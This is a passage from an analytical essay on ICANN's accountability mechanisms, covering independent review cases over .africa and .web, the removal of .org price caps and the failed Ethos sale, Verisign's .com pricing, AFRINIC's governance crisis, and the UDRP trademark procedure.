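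The panel ruled for DCA on 9 July 2015. The GAC had given no reasons for its advice, and the board's committee had accepted it without investigating whether the GAC had treated DCA fairly. The panel declared that the board's actions and inaction were inconsistent with ICANN's articles and bylaws. It therefore saw no need to rule on DCA's other complaints. It recommended that ICANN keep .africa on hold and let DCA's application go through the rest of the process.

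ICANN resumed the evaluation, and early in 2016 its evaluators concluded that DCA lacked the required government support. DCA had already sued in California. A federal judge's order delayed .africa for some months, but the case moved back to a state court, where the judge declined to keep blocking it. ICANN put .africa into the root zone in February 2017, with ZACR as its operator.

DCA's suit failed because of judicial estoppel, a rule that stops a party that has succeeded with one position in a legal proceeding from taking the opposite position in another. During the IRP, DCA's lawyers had argued that the panel should give binding rulings and allow a fuller hearing because the waiver left DCA with no access to the courts. A California trial judge held in 2019 that DCA could not then go to court over the same dispute, and a state appeals court agreed in 2021.

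Bekele, the head of the losing applicant, has written about the case repeatedly. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* is right in its main claims that DCA won its IRP and that estoppel ended the lawsuit before any trial of its evidence. But Bekele says little about what the panel had recommended. DCA's application did return to the process, where it failed on a requirement the panel had left in place. Whether ICANN conducted that second evaluation fairly is a separate question, which DCA wanted a court to examine. Bekele also writes that documents from the lawsuit revealed staff misconduct and "panel corruption". Since the evidence never went to trial, these remain one side's allegations.

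Bekele's complaint about estoppel deserves more weight. DCA lost the chance to challenge the waiver because its lawyers had accepted that it barred DCA from court. Ruby Glen went straight to court, where a judge enforced the waiver. Estoppel is defensible, since a party should not be able to win concessions from one tribunal by denying that it can use another. Even so, ICANN wrote the waiver, and it protected ICANN against both companies.

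### .web

Many in the industry once saw .web as the most likely competitor to .com. Seven companies applied for it in 2012. Under the Guidebook, rival applicants could settle the matter themselves if they all agreed. Six wanted a private auction, in which the losers would share the winning bid. The seventh, the little-known Nu Dotco, refused, which forced an auction whose proceeds would go to ICANN. Nu Dotco won in July 2016 with a bid of $135 million. Days later Verisign, which runs .com, disclosed that it had supplied the money and that Nu Dotco would ask ICANN for permission to transfer the .web contract to Verisign.

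The runner-up, Afilias, argued that the secret arrangement broke the Guidebook's rules, which barred applicants from transferring rights in an application and required them to report changes that made their information misleading. Ruby Glen's owner, Donuts, also complained. In November 2016, more than half of ICANN's directors discussed the complaints at a private session led by its top lawyers. They decided to take no action while the complainants were using ICANN's accountability procedures. ICANN did not disclose the session for more than three years.

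The Justice Department examined the deal's effect on competition and closed its investigation in January 2018 without acting. That June, ICANN's staff sent a contract to Nu Dotco, which signed it at once. A vice-president approved ICANN's signature, by which the staff would have settled a complaint that the board had chosen not to decide. Before ICANN signed, Afilias started the negotiation that precedes an IRP, and ICANN put .web back on hold.

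Afilias filed its IRP in November 2018, and a unanimous panel ruled in May 2021. According to Domain Incite's *.web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem*, the panel found that ICANN had "violated its commitment to make decisions by applying documented policies objectively and fairly". It ordered ICANN to pay nearly $1.2 million in costs and $450,000 towards Afilias's legal fees for an emergency request. But it refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or give .web to Afilias, and instead recommended that ICANN's board finally decide whether Nu Dotco's deal with Verisign had broken the rules, and keep .web on hold until then.

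Both sides claimed victory. Afilias announced that it had prevailed, while Verisign stressed that the panel had refused to overturn the auction. Afilias then asked the panel for an additional decision on the claims the panel had sent back to ICANN's board. This was the closest thing to an appeal, because there was no standing panel to hear one. The panel dismissed the request as frivolous in December 2021 and made Afilias pay ICANN's costs of answering it.

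The board took another sixteen months to decide. It invited long submissions and expert reports from Verisign, Nu Dotco and Afilias's successor, Altanovo, and on 30 April 2023 it decided that Nu Dotco had broken no rules. It found that the deal fell into a "gray area" that neither the Guidebook nor the auction rules directly addressed. Nu Dotco had remained the applicant throughout, and registries had often transferred their contracts after signing them. The board also thought it unfair to penalise Verisign for a deal that had come to light only because Verisign, as a public company, had to disclose it. It told staff to write clearer disclosure rules for the next round.

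The board gave reasons for its decision, but there are two grounds for doubting its impartiality. ICANN was holding the $135 million, and Murphy estimates, in reports collected with Domain Incite's *Verisign WILL get .web, ICANN rules*, that ICANN would probably have received no more than $79.1 million from Afilias if the board had disqualified Nu Dotco. No director stood to gain personally, because ICANN must use auction money for purposes consistent with its mission, but the organisation had an interest in the result. ICANN also blacked out its references to the contract between Verisign and Nu Dotco, which made it hard for outsiders to check the reasoning.

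Altanovo filed a second IRP in July 2023, alleging that ICANN's investigation of its complaints was biased and that Nu Dotco had misled ICANN to conceal the deal (Altanovo, 2023). No panel will rule on these claims, because Altanovo withdrew the case in July 2026, according to Bekele's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* in CircleID. On 22 July 2026, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root zone with Verisign as its registry, after the "successful resolution" of all the disputes on confidential terms. In *.web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, Murphy (2026) infers from the announcement that Verisign paid Altanovo to drop the case, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Trademark holders can register .web names from 10 December, according to Telecompaper's *Verisign to open initial batch of .web registrations on 10 December*.

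### Why panels defer to the board

ICANN defended this system most fully in its answer to the second .web case. It argued that an IRP panel exists to decide whether ICANN complied with its articles and bylaws, and that Altanovo was merely disagreeing with the substance of a decision the board had reached carefully. American courts defer to company directors in the same way, under the business judgment rule. The 2021 panel had accepted part of this argument, holding that it would be "improper" for the panel to dictate the consequences of any violation by Nu Dotco.

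There are good reasons for some deference to ICANN. Three arbitrators appointed for one dispute have no mandate to choose who runs a top-level domain. Verisign and Nu Dotco also took part in the first IRP only as friends of the court, with limited rights to argue, so if the panel had taken .web away from them, they would have lost it without a full hearing. Courts often send flawed government agency decisions back to the agency for similar reasons.

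ICANN went further, however, and argued that directors exercise fiduciary duties whenever they act as a board, so every claim about the board's conduct calls for deference. If that is correct, the exception would apply to most of the cases the rule covers. Although the bylaws promise an objective, fresh examination of each dispute, a panel reviewing a board decision could ask only whether it was reasonable. Deference makes more sense on a question like whether the internet needs more top-level domains, which directors may well understand better than arbitrators. But directors have no special advantage in reading the Guidebook's rule on transfers, which is the sort of question arbitrators routinely decide. The settlement leaves this dispute about the bylaws unresolved for the next claimant.

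### How often claimants win

Murphy counted more than twenty IRPs filed in the sixteen years to 2024 and described ICANN's ratio of wins to losses as "not great". The table covers nine of the decided cases, with dates running from each filing to the main ruling.

| Claimant and domain | Years | Who prevailed | Main finding | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM, .xxx | 2008–2010 | ICM | The board reopened a question it had settled | ICANN approved .xxx in 2011 |
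| DCA, .africa | 2013–2015 | DCA | The board accepted GAC advice without enough inquiry | The rival applicant received .africa in 2017 |
| Booking.com, .hotels | 2014–2015 | ICANN | The board broke no bylaw in handling a ruling on similar names | Booking.com later won .hotels at auction |
| Dot Registry, .inc, .llc and .llp | 2014–2016 | Dot Registry | The board did not properly examine a complaint about the evaluation | Other companies received .inc and .llc |
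| Gulf Cooperation Council, .persiangulf | 2014–2016 | The Council | The board gave almost no reasons for letting the application proceed | .persiangulf has not entered the root zone |
| Amazon, .amazon | 2016–2017 | Amazon | The board did not judge governments' objections for itself | ICANN approved .amazon in 2019 |
| Afilias, .web | 2018–2021 | Afilias | The board failed to decide a serious complaint | The board rejected the complaint in 2023, and Verisign received .web in 2026 |
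| Namecheap, price caps in .org and other domains | 2020–2022 | Namecheap | ICANN breached its bylaws in removing the caps | The contracts stayed as they were |
| GCCIX, .gcc | 2021–2025 | ICANN | The claimant had lost its legal capacity | The parties were still disputing costs in July 2025 |

Two of these cases often appear under the wrong description. Bekele lists a case about ".registry", but the claimant was named Dot Registry and wanted .inc, .llc and .llp. Bekele also reports that a panel dismissed the .persiangulf case in January 2026 because the claimant had ceased to exist in 2018, but those facts match the .gcc case. The Gulf Cooperation Council won the .persiangulf case, as Domaining Africa's *GCC vs ICANN IRP faults the ICANN Board's Barebones Resolution* reports. The .gcc claimant, GCCIX, was a Bahraini company with no connection to the Council. *ICANN wins IRP because complainant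 literally doesn't exist* (Murphy, 2025) reported the dismissal of its case in February 2025. Bekele's date may refer to a ruling on costs, which GCCIX (2025) was still contesting in July 2025. ICANN raised GCCIX's non-existence in an April 2024 filing, so the problem did not go unnoticed for eight years.

Claimants prevailed in seven of the nine cases, but this is weak evidence of how often ICANN makes mistakes. Few people can afford an IRP, and those who can are likely to file only when they have a strong case or a lot of money at stake. ICANN can settle a weak case before a panel rules on it, and the terms may stay secret, as they have for .web. The table also leaves out some of ICANN's wins, including those over .webs and .merck. "Prevailed" is a crude label too, since it covers both Amazon, which got its domain, and Afilias, which did not.

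The table is more useful for comparing what the winners got. Bekele argues that claimants win and then get nothing. That fits .africa, Dot Registry, .web and Namecheap, but the other three of the seven winners got what they wanted, because .xxx and .amazon went ahead and .persiangulf did not. In those three cases, no competing applicant wanted to run the same domain. In the .africa, Dot Registry and .web cases, giving the claimant a remedy would have meant taking the domain from someone else, and the panels left that choice to ICANN. With so few cases this is only a pattern, but it makes sense, because a mistake is much harder to undo once another party has a claim to the result.

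The cases also show that an outside body that can demand documents and publish its findings has some value, even when it cannot award the domain. In both .africa and .amazon, panels faulted the board for following governments' advice without weighing it independently. The .amazon panel held that the board had "failed in its duty to independently evaluate" whether there were good public policy reasons behind that advice. The .web panel's work revealed the private meeting of November 2016. Panel decisions also help future applicants, because later panels must take them into account.

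### What an appeal would need if an agent is cut off within minutes

Suppose the travel agent from the first section is one of thousands that a small company operates, and a security filter mistakes the agents for a group of bots testing stolen passwords. Within minutes, the agents can no longer reach most airline websites. The company's problem is more urgent than DCA's or Afilias's was. Those applicants were seeking domains they had never held, and an order preserving the status quo protected them while they argued. Such an order wouldn't help the company, because the block takes effect before anyone can object and the order would leave it in place.

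Even ICANN's fastest procedure would be too slow for disputes over blocked agents. A person who wants urgent reconsideration must ask within two business days, and the committee has two more to respond. The person then has two days to complete the request, and the committee has seven days after that to make a recommendation to the board. This can take about two weeks, and it starts only when the board has posted a resolution, whereas a filter can block thousands of agents without any meeting or resolution.

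Requiring a hearing before every block would be unreasonable. If the agents really were testing stolen passwords, even an hour's delay could harm the people whose accounts they were attacking. The safeguards would therefore have to come soon after the block. The operator would first need to know that a block exists, who imposed it and roughly why, in a form that its software can read. Without this, it cannot tell a deliberate block from a technical fault or know where to complain.

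It would then need someone with the power to lift the block within hours. A sensible default would be to restore access at a reduced rate unless the body that imposed the block can show evidence of continuing harm. That puts the burden of proof on the body with the records, as ICANN's registry contract does when ICANN wants to terminate it. ICANN's test for interim relief in an IRP would be too hard for a small operator to meet, because it requires the claimant to show irreparable harm, a serious case and hardship tipping "decidedly" in its favour.

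An independent reviewer could then take up the case within days. The main question would usually be factual, such as whether these agents sent the suspicious requests, so the reviewer would have no reason to defer to anyone's business judgment. The reviewer should be able to order the body to restore access and to correct any warning it has passed to other companies. Such an order would be easier to give than one over .web, because readmitting one agent takes nothing from another. Restoring access would not recover the bookings lost in the meantime, so serious errors might also warrant compensation, which the IRP does not offer.

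Two features of ICANN's system are worth copying. Anyone materially affected can complain, whether or not they have a contract with ICANN. An agent's operator is affected without having a contract when the host works for the airline. ICANN also publishes IRP rulings, so others can see whether it repeats a mistake. But its review process would be too expensive. A company that has lost a few thousand dollars of bookings cannot spend several hundred thousand on arbitrators, so the body that imposes the blocks would have to pay for most of the review.

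Attackers can use cheap appeals too. Someone running a million malicious bots could file a million complaints, and a detailed explanation of each block would help them evade the next one. A reviewer could require operators to identify themselves, group similar complaints and dismiss frivolous ones, as IRP panels already can. The reviewer could also see sensitive evidence in full while the operator sees only a summary. Because operators would get less than a full hearing, the body should not also ask them to give up their right to go to court.

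## Capture and entrenchment in the registries for .org and .com

An IRP can establish that ICANN broke a rule in one dispute. It is much less useful against capture, in which a body comes to favour the companies it should restrain, often without breaking any rule. Capture is hard to prove because a decision that benefits a company may also be the right one. But outsiders can check who funds the body, who holds its seats, whether public comment ever changes its decisions, and whether its staff go on to work for the companies it regulates. Entrenchment is a separate problem, because a company can be too hard to replace even if nobody at ICANN favours it.

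### Who pays for ICANN and who votes

ICANN has been taking in roughly $145 million a year, nearly all of it from registries and registrars. Most of this comes from small annual charges on each domain name. Registrars pay ICANN 20 cents for a .com name, according to *.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026* (2026), and the registry, Verisign, pays about another 25 cents. With around 160 million names, .com provides about half of ICANN's income. The registrars' charge takes effect only if registrars paying two-thirds of the total approve it.

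ICANN therefore has good reason to get along with a few large companies, especially Verisign. But it charges a fee for each domain name rather than a share of the price, so it gains nothing if Verisign raises the price of .com, and it loses a little if some customers give up their names. This funding gives ICANN a motive to avoid quarrels with registries, which is weaker than a motive to increase their profits.

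The Generic Names Supporting Organization writes policy for generic domains. Its council has twenty votes, divided between two houses. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house. In the other, commercial groups such as trademark owners and internet providers have six votes, non-commercial groups have six, and an independent appointee has one. A policy needs a majority in both houses, so the registries and registrars can block any proposal if they vote together, but they cannot pass one alone. They defend this veto by arguing that the policies bind them by contract and most of the other voters only indirectly.

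The council had no vote on the prices of .org or .com, because ICANN settles those in negotiations with each registry.

### How .org lost its price caps

The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit, has run .org since 2003. It belongs to the Internet Society, a charity that promotes internet access and open standards and gets much of its income from PIR. PIR's 2013 contract capped the wholesale price, which registrars pay for each name, at $8.25 a year and let the cap rise by 10 per cent annually. ICANN's staff and PIR began negotiating a new contract in May 2018. In March 2019 ICANN published a draft that removed the cap, and proposed the same change for .info and .biz.

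ICANN wanted to move the older domains onto the standard contract it had used for more than 1,200 newer ones, which has no price caps. It said the US government had imposed the caps when there were few top-level domains, and that customers now had plenty of choice. Customers could also renew for up to ten years at the old price before any increase took effect.

Commenters replied that an established charity cannot easily switch to another domain. It would have to change every email address, reprint its materials and persuade donors that the new website was genuine, and a stranger might register its old name. Some also objected to treating .org like the newer domains. Companies had risked their own money to launch those, whereas PIR had taken over a domain that already had millions of names and a reputation among nonprofits.

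ICANN received more than 3,200 comments on .org. Over 3,000 opposed the change and six individuals supported it, according to a letter by California's Attorney General quoted in IP Twins' *ORG* (2020). Most comments seem to have come from a template by the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors, who want cheap renewals, so the count overstates how many people had studied the draft. But National Public Radio, the YMCA and the National Geographic Society, which use .org names without trading in them, also objected. So did the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which represents nonprofits on ICANN's council and called the change "potentially troubling" in its *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement*.

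ICANN's staff summarised the objections fairly but did not change the pricing terms, and ICANN signed the uncapped contract on 30 June 2019. The arbitrators who later reviewed the decision compared ICANN's explanations from before and after the comments and found them almost identical (Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth, 2022, *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel*).

Public comment had worked in 2006, when ICANN considered removing the price caps from .org and .info. It received more than 2,000 comments, and the board told it to restore the caps. In 2019, according to an ICANN statement reported by Domain Incite, chief executive Göran Marby decided to remove the caps after briefing the board at two workshops. The board supported him but held no formal vote, so no director had to explain in public why the objections were wrong.

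### The attempt to sell .org

On 13 November 2019, less than five months after the new contract, the Internet Society announced that it was selling PIR to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm founded that year. The price was $1.13 billion, about twelve times PIR's 2018 revenue. PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. The Internet Society would exchange its yearly payments from PIR, more than $48 million in 2018, for an endowment of about $1 billion.

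Several people involved in the .org sale had worked at ICANN or with each other. The Register's *Internet world despairs as non-profit .org sold for $$$$* (2019) traced connections between the buyer, Ethos, and Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016. Chehadé was advising on the deal and later became co-head of Ethos, according to Domain Name Wire. Ethos's website listed two employees. One, Nora Abusitta-Ouri, had been a senior vice-president at ICANN. The other, Ethos's founder Erik Brooks, came from Abry Partners, which had bought the domain company Donuts and put another former ICANN executive, Akram Atallah, in charge of it. PIR's chief executive, Jon Nevett, had co-founded Donuts.

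None of this proves that ICANN removed the caps to help a buyer. ICANN had published the uncapped draft by 18 March 2019, and the earliest known trace of Ethos is a domain name that Chehadé registered on 7 May, according to the Internet Governance Project. However, former officials can profit from a decision they did not influence, because knowing how ICANN writes and enforces its contracts helps them see what an uncapped registry is worth.

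PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. Nonprofits organised against the sale, and members of Congress wrote to ICANN. Protesters handed the board a petition in Los Angeles in January 2020, and ICANN held a public forum on the sale in March. ICANN sent PIR questions three times, and the two agreed to extend the deadline five times. ITPro's *ICANN board blocks private equity firm's .org purchase* reports that Ethos promised to limit price rises and create a council of outside experts.

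California's Attorney General, Xavier Becerra, who supervised ICANN as a charity, asked for information in January. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the sale, citing the loan, the secrecy about Ethos's investors and plans, and the risk that the registry might fail. He also threatened "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. The letter appears to have disrupted the board's plan to decide that week, according to CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California's Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020).

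The board refused consent on 30 April. It explained in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) that PIR would take on debt that benefited the Internet Society and the investors but not .org. Nonprofits would also lose the protection of PIR's charitable status and would depend on a new council and on ICANN's enforcement of the contract.

Becerra's letter is the most likely reason for the refusal. ICANN had removed the caps despite opposition just as one-sided as the opposition to the sale, but this time a public official with authority over ICANN had threatened to act. Sources told The Register that the letter had unnerved ICANN enough to delay the decision, according to Gizmodo's *Sale of .org Registry to Private Equity Vampires Stalled*. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggests that ICANN may have weighed a lawsuit from Ethos against a fight with Becerra.

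This falls short of proof, because the board had its own doubts about the deal and nobody outside it knows how it would have voted in mid-April. The campaign also deserves some of the credit, since Becerra might well have ignored the sale if nobody had complained.

Ethos replied that ICANN had "overstepped its purview", which it said covered only the security, stability and reliability of the registry. ICANN answered that the contract let it consider all the circumstances, including the public interest. That is a broad power for a private body, and other registries have reason to worry about how ICANN might use it. In June 2019, ICANN had also given up the clause that limited what any owner could charge .org's customers. That decision fits poorly with blocking the sale ten months later, partly to protect those customers from an owner that wanted profits.

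### Namecheap's challenge to the uncapped contracts

The registrar Namecheap filed an IRP over the caps in February 2020. It buys names at the wholesale price, so it had a commercial interest in winning as well as customers to protect. In December 2022 Hendrix and colleagues declared that ICANN had broken its articles and bylaws because it had not acted openly and transparently, its staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board, and it had not followed the procedures meant to ensure that it served the global public interest. The panel rejected a claim of discrimination and ruled that the complaint about .biz had come too late.

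Namecheap's economists pointed out that the price of .org rose from $6 in 2008 to nearly $10 in 2016, while .com stayed below $8. Over the next five years, PIR's costs fell but its price did not. ICANN's economist, Dennis Carlton, told the panel he would have lowered the price if he "were a cost regulator". He still thought price caps were unnecessary, because PIR was a nonprofit and had promised not to raise prices unreasonably.

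The panel objected that ICANN had never explained its view of .org's market power, meaning the ability to charge well above a competitive price. ICANN had claimed lawyer-client privilege over almost all its internal documents, which left "virtually no documentary record" of why it thought the caps were no longer needed. The panel did not decide who was right about .org's market power.

The panel, which could only recommend remedies, advised the board to study the question in an open process with a wide range of participants, and to hire an economist or explain why not. If the board decided that caps served the public interest, the panel recommended that it try to negotiate them back into the contracts, which would have required both registries to agree.

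ICANN hired Gregory Leonard of the consulting firm Charles River Associates, who concluded in February 2024 that neither .org nor .info had substantial and lasting market power. Leonard reasoned that if the price caps had been holding prices down, prices should have jumped once the caps were removed. But .org's price had not changed, and .info's had risen no faster than the old cap would have allowed. Namecheap answered that the registries were probably waiting for the litigation to end, and that Leonard had not estimated how many customers would leave if prices rose. Leonard said the available price data were too poor for such an estimate.

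On 10 November 2024 the board voted to leave both contracts without caps. ICANN's *Minutes* (2024) record thirteen votes in favour and two abstentions, one by a director whose employer runs a registry. The board had made the decision itself and published its reasons, which corrected the main faults the panel had found. But the process was less open than the panel had recommended. ICANN published Leonard's report and invited Namecheap to respond, and the board looked again at the comments from 2019, but the minutes mention no new public consultation.

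Namecheap then went to a California court, which confirmed the panel's award in February 2025. Namecheap also asked the court to make ICANN approach the two registries about price controls, but the court refused on 31 July. It wrote that ICANN had considered the panel's recommendations, so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce" (order quoted in Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). Namecheap had also started a second IRP, but withdrew it that November before any ruling (Murphy, 2026, *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*). After almost six years, it had won three declarations and a refund of $58,750. ICANN had paid nearly all of the roughly $856,000 cost of the first panel and its administration.

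Prices since 2019 support part of each side's case. By August 2025, PIR still had not raised the price of .org, while the commercial company Identity Digital had raised the price of .info every year, from $10.84 to $19. Leonard was right that the .info price stayed within the old limit, since six annual rises of 10 per cent would have brought it to $19.20. But it rose by 75 per cent in six years, nearly three times as much as American consumer prices. The same contract change had very different results for the two domains, and the most obvious difference between them is that a nonprofit runs .org. Becerra and the campaigners may have done more to hold down the price of .org than the caps would have.

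### Why nobody can bid for .com

Verisign acquired .com in 2000 when it bought Network Solutions. Its six-year contract with ICANN renews automatically unless a court or arbitrator has found Verisign in fundamental breach and Verisign has failed to fix the breach. The contract last renewed in December 2024. ICANN has no right to reopen it merely to get a better deal, so a rival that offered to run .com equally well for half the price could not bid for it. Most of ICANN's other registries have a similar presumption of renewal. Bopanna (2019) questioned the need for this presumption in *CIS Response to ICANN's proposed renewal of .org Registry*, written on behalf of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group.

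The US government still limits the price of .com, under an agreement between Verisign and the Department of Commerce that outlasted the handover of 2016. The Department froze the wholesale price at $7.85 in 2012. In 2018 it allowed rises of up to 7 per cent in each of the last four years of every six-year period, reasoning that new domains and social media had given customers more choice. ICANN copied the formula into its own contract with Verisign in 2020, despite thousands of objections. In the same deal, Verisign agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for work on DNS security. ICANN said that it was not a price regulator and was following the government's decision. The government had indeed set the formula, but taking the money at the same time made ICANN look less independent.

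The wholesale price is now $10.97, after a full 7 per cent rise from $10.26 on 1 November 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* that Verisign has used every increase the formula has allowed, apart from a pause early in the Covid-19 pandemic. If it takes the remaining three, the price will rise to $11.73, $12.55 and then $13.42, the figure given in Domain Name Wire's *Verisign raising wholesale .com prices* (2026). That final price would be 71 per cent above the old frozen price. Four rises of 7 per cent add about 31 per cent in total, or an average of about 4.6 per cent a year counting the two years without a rise. Another full cycle would take the price above $17.50.

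The rise from $10.26 to $13.42 costs the owner of a single name $3.16 a year, but across 160 million names it comes to about $500 million a year. Verisign therefore has far more reason to defend the formula than any ordinary customer has to oppose it. Most of the organised opposition comes from registrars and domain investors, who sell or own names in bulk.

| Domain | Registry | Limit on wholesale price rises | Latest reported price |
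|---|---|---|---|
| .com | Verisign, a company | 7 per cent in four years out of six | $10.97 from November 2026 |
| .net | Verisign, a company | 10 per cent a year | $12.00 from March 2027, up from $10.91 |
| .org | PIR, a nonprofit | None since 2019 | Just under $10, unchanged from 2019 to August 2025 |
| .info | Identity Digital, a company | None since 2019 | $19 in August 2025, up from $10.84 in 2019 |

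Verisign and ICANN defend automatic renewal mainly on grounds of continuity and security. Verisign says it has kept .com's lookup service running without interruption for more than 25 years. Daily queries to its systems grew from about 2 billion in 2000 to more than 50 billion in 2010, according to RTTNews' *VeriSign Announces Increase In Registry Domain Name Fees For .com And .net*. If a new operator made a serious mistake, banks, hospitals and email services could become unreachable worldwide. A company that might lose the contract in six years would also have less reason to invest in spare capacity, and the cheapest bidder might skimp on security.

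These are strong reasons to make transfers rare and slow and to judge bids on reliability before price, but weaker reasons to rule out competition altogether. ICANN has put two old domains out to tender. It moved .org from Verisign to PIR after a competition in 2002, when .org had fewer than three million names. In 2005 Verisign had to compete for .net and kept it, but the maximum price fell from $6 to $4.25. These cases do not prove that .com could move safely, because .org was small and .net did not change operators. The .net tender does suggest that even the threat of losing a contract can save customers money.

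Security does not explain the price either, because Verisign could charge much less and still pay for its network. Its operating margin in 2025 was 68 per cent, among the highest of large American companies. Its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, complains that registrars can charge whatever they like while Verisign cannot. But customers who dislike a registrar's price can move their .com names to another, and every registrar has to buy from Verisign. The Biden administration apparently wanted lower prices when the agreement came up for renewal in 2024, but the pricing formula remained in place.

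ICANN's dependence on Verisign's fees is a warning sign of capture, but capture explains only part of Verisign's position. A department of an elected government wrote the price formula. Verisign keeps its position mostly because of the renewal clause and because it is hard for customers to abandon a name, and neither would change if ICANN replaced its whole board and staff.

### AFRINIC and the opposite failure

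A private body can also have too little protection from the people it regulates. AFRINIC, a nonprofit in Mauritius, hands out internet addresses in Africa. In 2020 and 2021 it tried to take back more than six million valuable addresses from Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles, which it accused of using them outside the agreed terms. Cloud Innovation denied the accusation and sued, and in 2021 a Mauritian court temporarily froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. Dozens of cases followed. From 2022 AFRINIC had no working board, and in 2023 a court appointed a receiver. An election in June 2025 collapsed amid allegations about misused powers of attorney, and its members did not elect a new board until that September. Existing addresses kept working throughout. AFRINIC's members could elect its directors, a power ICANN's individual users have lost at ICANN, and courts were willing to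 hear them. Those rights did not keep AFRINIC running once a commercial dispute had spread to its elections.

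## How far ICANN goes in policing conduct

ICANN's contracts could also be used to punish what people do with their domain names. A registrar can switch off a name in minutes, which takes down the website and email addresses that depend on it, and ICANN can end the accreditation of a registrar that breaks its rules. Trademark owners, police forces and governments have often asked ICANN to use this power against bad behaviour, and ICANN has mostly refused. It has agreed only for disputes over the names themselves and a short list of security threats, and it has usually left others to decide each case.

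### Why the bylaws keep ICANN away from content

ICANN's 2013 registrar contract required registrars to investigate reports of abuse and "respond appropriately". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, pointed out that people who wanted websites taken down could then argue that they were only asking ICANN to enforce its own contract, even if that meant making registrars judge what their customers published.

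ICANN's compliance chief, Allen Grogan, rejected the argument that ICANN should police website content in a June 2015 post called "ICANN Is Not the Internet Content Police". More than two dozen countries penalised blasphemy, and some banned speech about homosexuality while others banned attacks on gay people. A rule against "illegal" websites would therefore force ICANN to choose between national laws. Suspending a domain name could put a company out of business, and many legal systems allow suspension only after both sides have had a hearing. ICANN had slightly more than 300 staff, about two dozen of them in compliance, and could not demand evidence. Neither ICANN nor a registrar could remove an individual page from a website.

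This was only the staff's reading of a contract, and later staff could have read the contract differently. The working group that redesigned ICANN's accountability before the 2016 handover, CCWG-Accountability, turned that reading into a firmer rule. Its *Annex 05* (2016) proposed that ICANN should have only the powers its bylaws list, and that the board should not be able to change those provisions alone. *regulatory/mission issue WS2*, a participant's message to the group's mailing list, warned that dropping the clause on content at the last minute could weaken political support for the handover.

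Under a bylaw in its *Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, ICANN "shall not regulate" online services that rely on domain names or internet addresses, or "the content that such services carry or provide", except where its mission expressly covers them. That mission is to keep the systems of names and numbers stable and secure.

The exception for ICANN's own mission addresses an objection raised during the drafting. In *Attempt to summarize discussion regarding Mission and Contract*, a participant objected that registries and registrars are themselves services that use the internet's identifiers, and that ICANN regulates them all the time. The final text lets ICANN do so on a listed set of topics, including disputes over the registration of names, where its policies may take account of how the owner uses the name. The bylaw also protects contracts already in force on 1 October 2016 and lets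 ICANN enforce "public interest commitments" that serve its mission. These exceptions make the limit much less absolute than "shall not regulate" suggests.

### The trademark procedure

The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) is ICANN's oldest rule about conduct. ICANN adopted it in 1999 to combat cybersquatting, which means registering a domain name to exploit someone else's trademark. Everyone who registers a generic domain name accepts the policy in their contract with the registrar.

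Suppose a biscuit manufacturer believes that the bakery in Lyon has copied its trademark. It sends a complaint to one of the dispute providers ICANN has approved. The largest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, which charges $1,500 for a case with one panellist and up to five domain names. The registrar locks the name so the bakery cannot sell or move it, but the website keeps working. The bakery has 20 days to answer. The provider then appoints one panellist, unless either side asks for three. If the bakery asks for three, it must pay half the higher fee.

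The panel normally decides from written submissions within 14 days of its appointment. The manufacturer must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the bakery has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the bakery registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith. A bakery that has traded under the name for years should win on the second point alone. If the manufacturer proves all three, the panel can order the registrar to cancel the name or transfer it, but cannot award damages.

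The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the order. If the bakery sues during that time, in a court with jurisdiction under the policy, the registrar takes no action on the name until the case ends. The court can consider the dispute afresh, but how much this helps depends on the country. American law gives an owner in this position a specific right to sue, while an English judge held in 2015 that the UDRP itself gives a losing owner no claim.

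The UDRP is much cheaper and quicker than the IRP, and its panels can order the result instead of recommending it. People also use it far more. WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Some of these fell under similar policies for country domains. WIPO (2026) puts its total over 25 years at more than 80,000 cases. But GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* found that decisions by all five providers together fell very slightly, and that providers other than WIPO issued about 44 per cent of them.

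### Whether the panels are fair

The trademark owner chooses the provider, so a provider that wants more business has a reason to please trademark owners. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, looked for signs of this in *Fair.com?* (2001), a study of more than 3,000 decisions. Complainants won about 82 per cent of cases at WIPO and 83 per cent at the National Arbitration Forum, now called FORUM. They won only 63 per cent at eResolution, a provider that attracted few cases and closed later that year.

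Geist also found that complainants won 83 per cent of cases decided by a single panellist, whom the provider picks, but 60 per cent of those decided by three, whom the parties help to choose. At the National Arbitration Forum, six people decided 53 per cent of the single-panellist cases, and complainants won 94 per cent of those.

Defenders of the UDRP replied that many owners never answer the complaint. These owners nearly always lose, often because they are plainly cybersquatters. Since they don't answer, they never ask for three panellists, so the single-panellist cases include most of the easy ones. This is a good objection to the comparison between 83 and 60 per cent. It explains less well why so many cases went to six people, although a provider might reasonably send uncontested cases to panellists who deal with them quickly.

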